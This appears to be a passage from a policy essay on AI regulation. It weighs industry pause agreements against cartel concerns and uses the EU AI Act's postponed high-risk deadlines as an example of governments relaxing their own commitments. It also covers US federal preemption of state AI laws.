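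A second objection to an agreement among the companies themselves is that it would create a cartel. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) says, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The agreement does resemble one. In the numerical example, it lowers the cost of pausing because customers cannot get a better model elsewhere, and a cartel benefits its members in the same way. But a safety agreement restricts only dangerous work, ends when the safeguards are ready and lets outsiders check both. A law would avoid much of the difficulty because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

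VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, take the companies' appeals at face value and write that the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other". A company that distrusts only its rivals needs them to be bound as well, but one that distrusts itself needs someone else to hold the power to release it from its commitments. The proposals cover this second need in much less detail.

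### Governments can change their minds too

A law moves the problem to the legislature, which can also promise strict rules years ahead and relax them once they become a burden. The EU did this with part of its AI Act. The act, which became law in 2024, required companies to meet its duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a postponement. In spring 2026, the European Parliament and the member states both backed new dates of December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

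The Commission's main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This was partly new information, but standards are often late, and the act could have tied the duties to them from the beginning. The case also resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. A company that expects a postponement has little reason to prepare. If few companies prepare, enforcing the law on time becomes more disruptive, and the government has a better reason to postpone it. Companies that prepared early took on an expense that their competitors put off, and they may be slower to prepare next time.

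However, the EU kept its dates for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". These rules affect a small number of developers, most of which already had safety frameworks, so a delay would have avoided less disruption. The comparison suggests that a legal deadline is more likely to hold when companies have already done much of the work. It does not show whether the EU would enforce a duty that required one of them to stop.

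Governments may find that harder than companies do. A pause at home could hand the lead to another country, and a president would feel Amodei's worry about authoritarian states at least as strongly. The officials who made the promise may also have left by then, a problem Patell and Guest raise about states' promises of restraint. In the United States, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as meeting political intransigence in September. Congress would write any federal law, and Parekh notes that control of both houses passes to Democrats in January 2027.

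Having several governments regulate the same companies offers some protection. If three governments had similar rules and each independently had a 50% chance of relaxing them, the chance of all three doing so would be one in eight. But the chances are not independent, because the same companies make the same complaints everywhere. Congress could also remove the duties in California, New York and Illinois with a single law, if it were worded broadly enough. A draft bill by the representatives who later introduced the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though the company has promised to rewrite that part.
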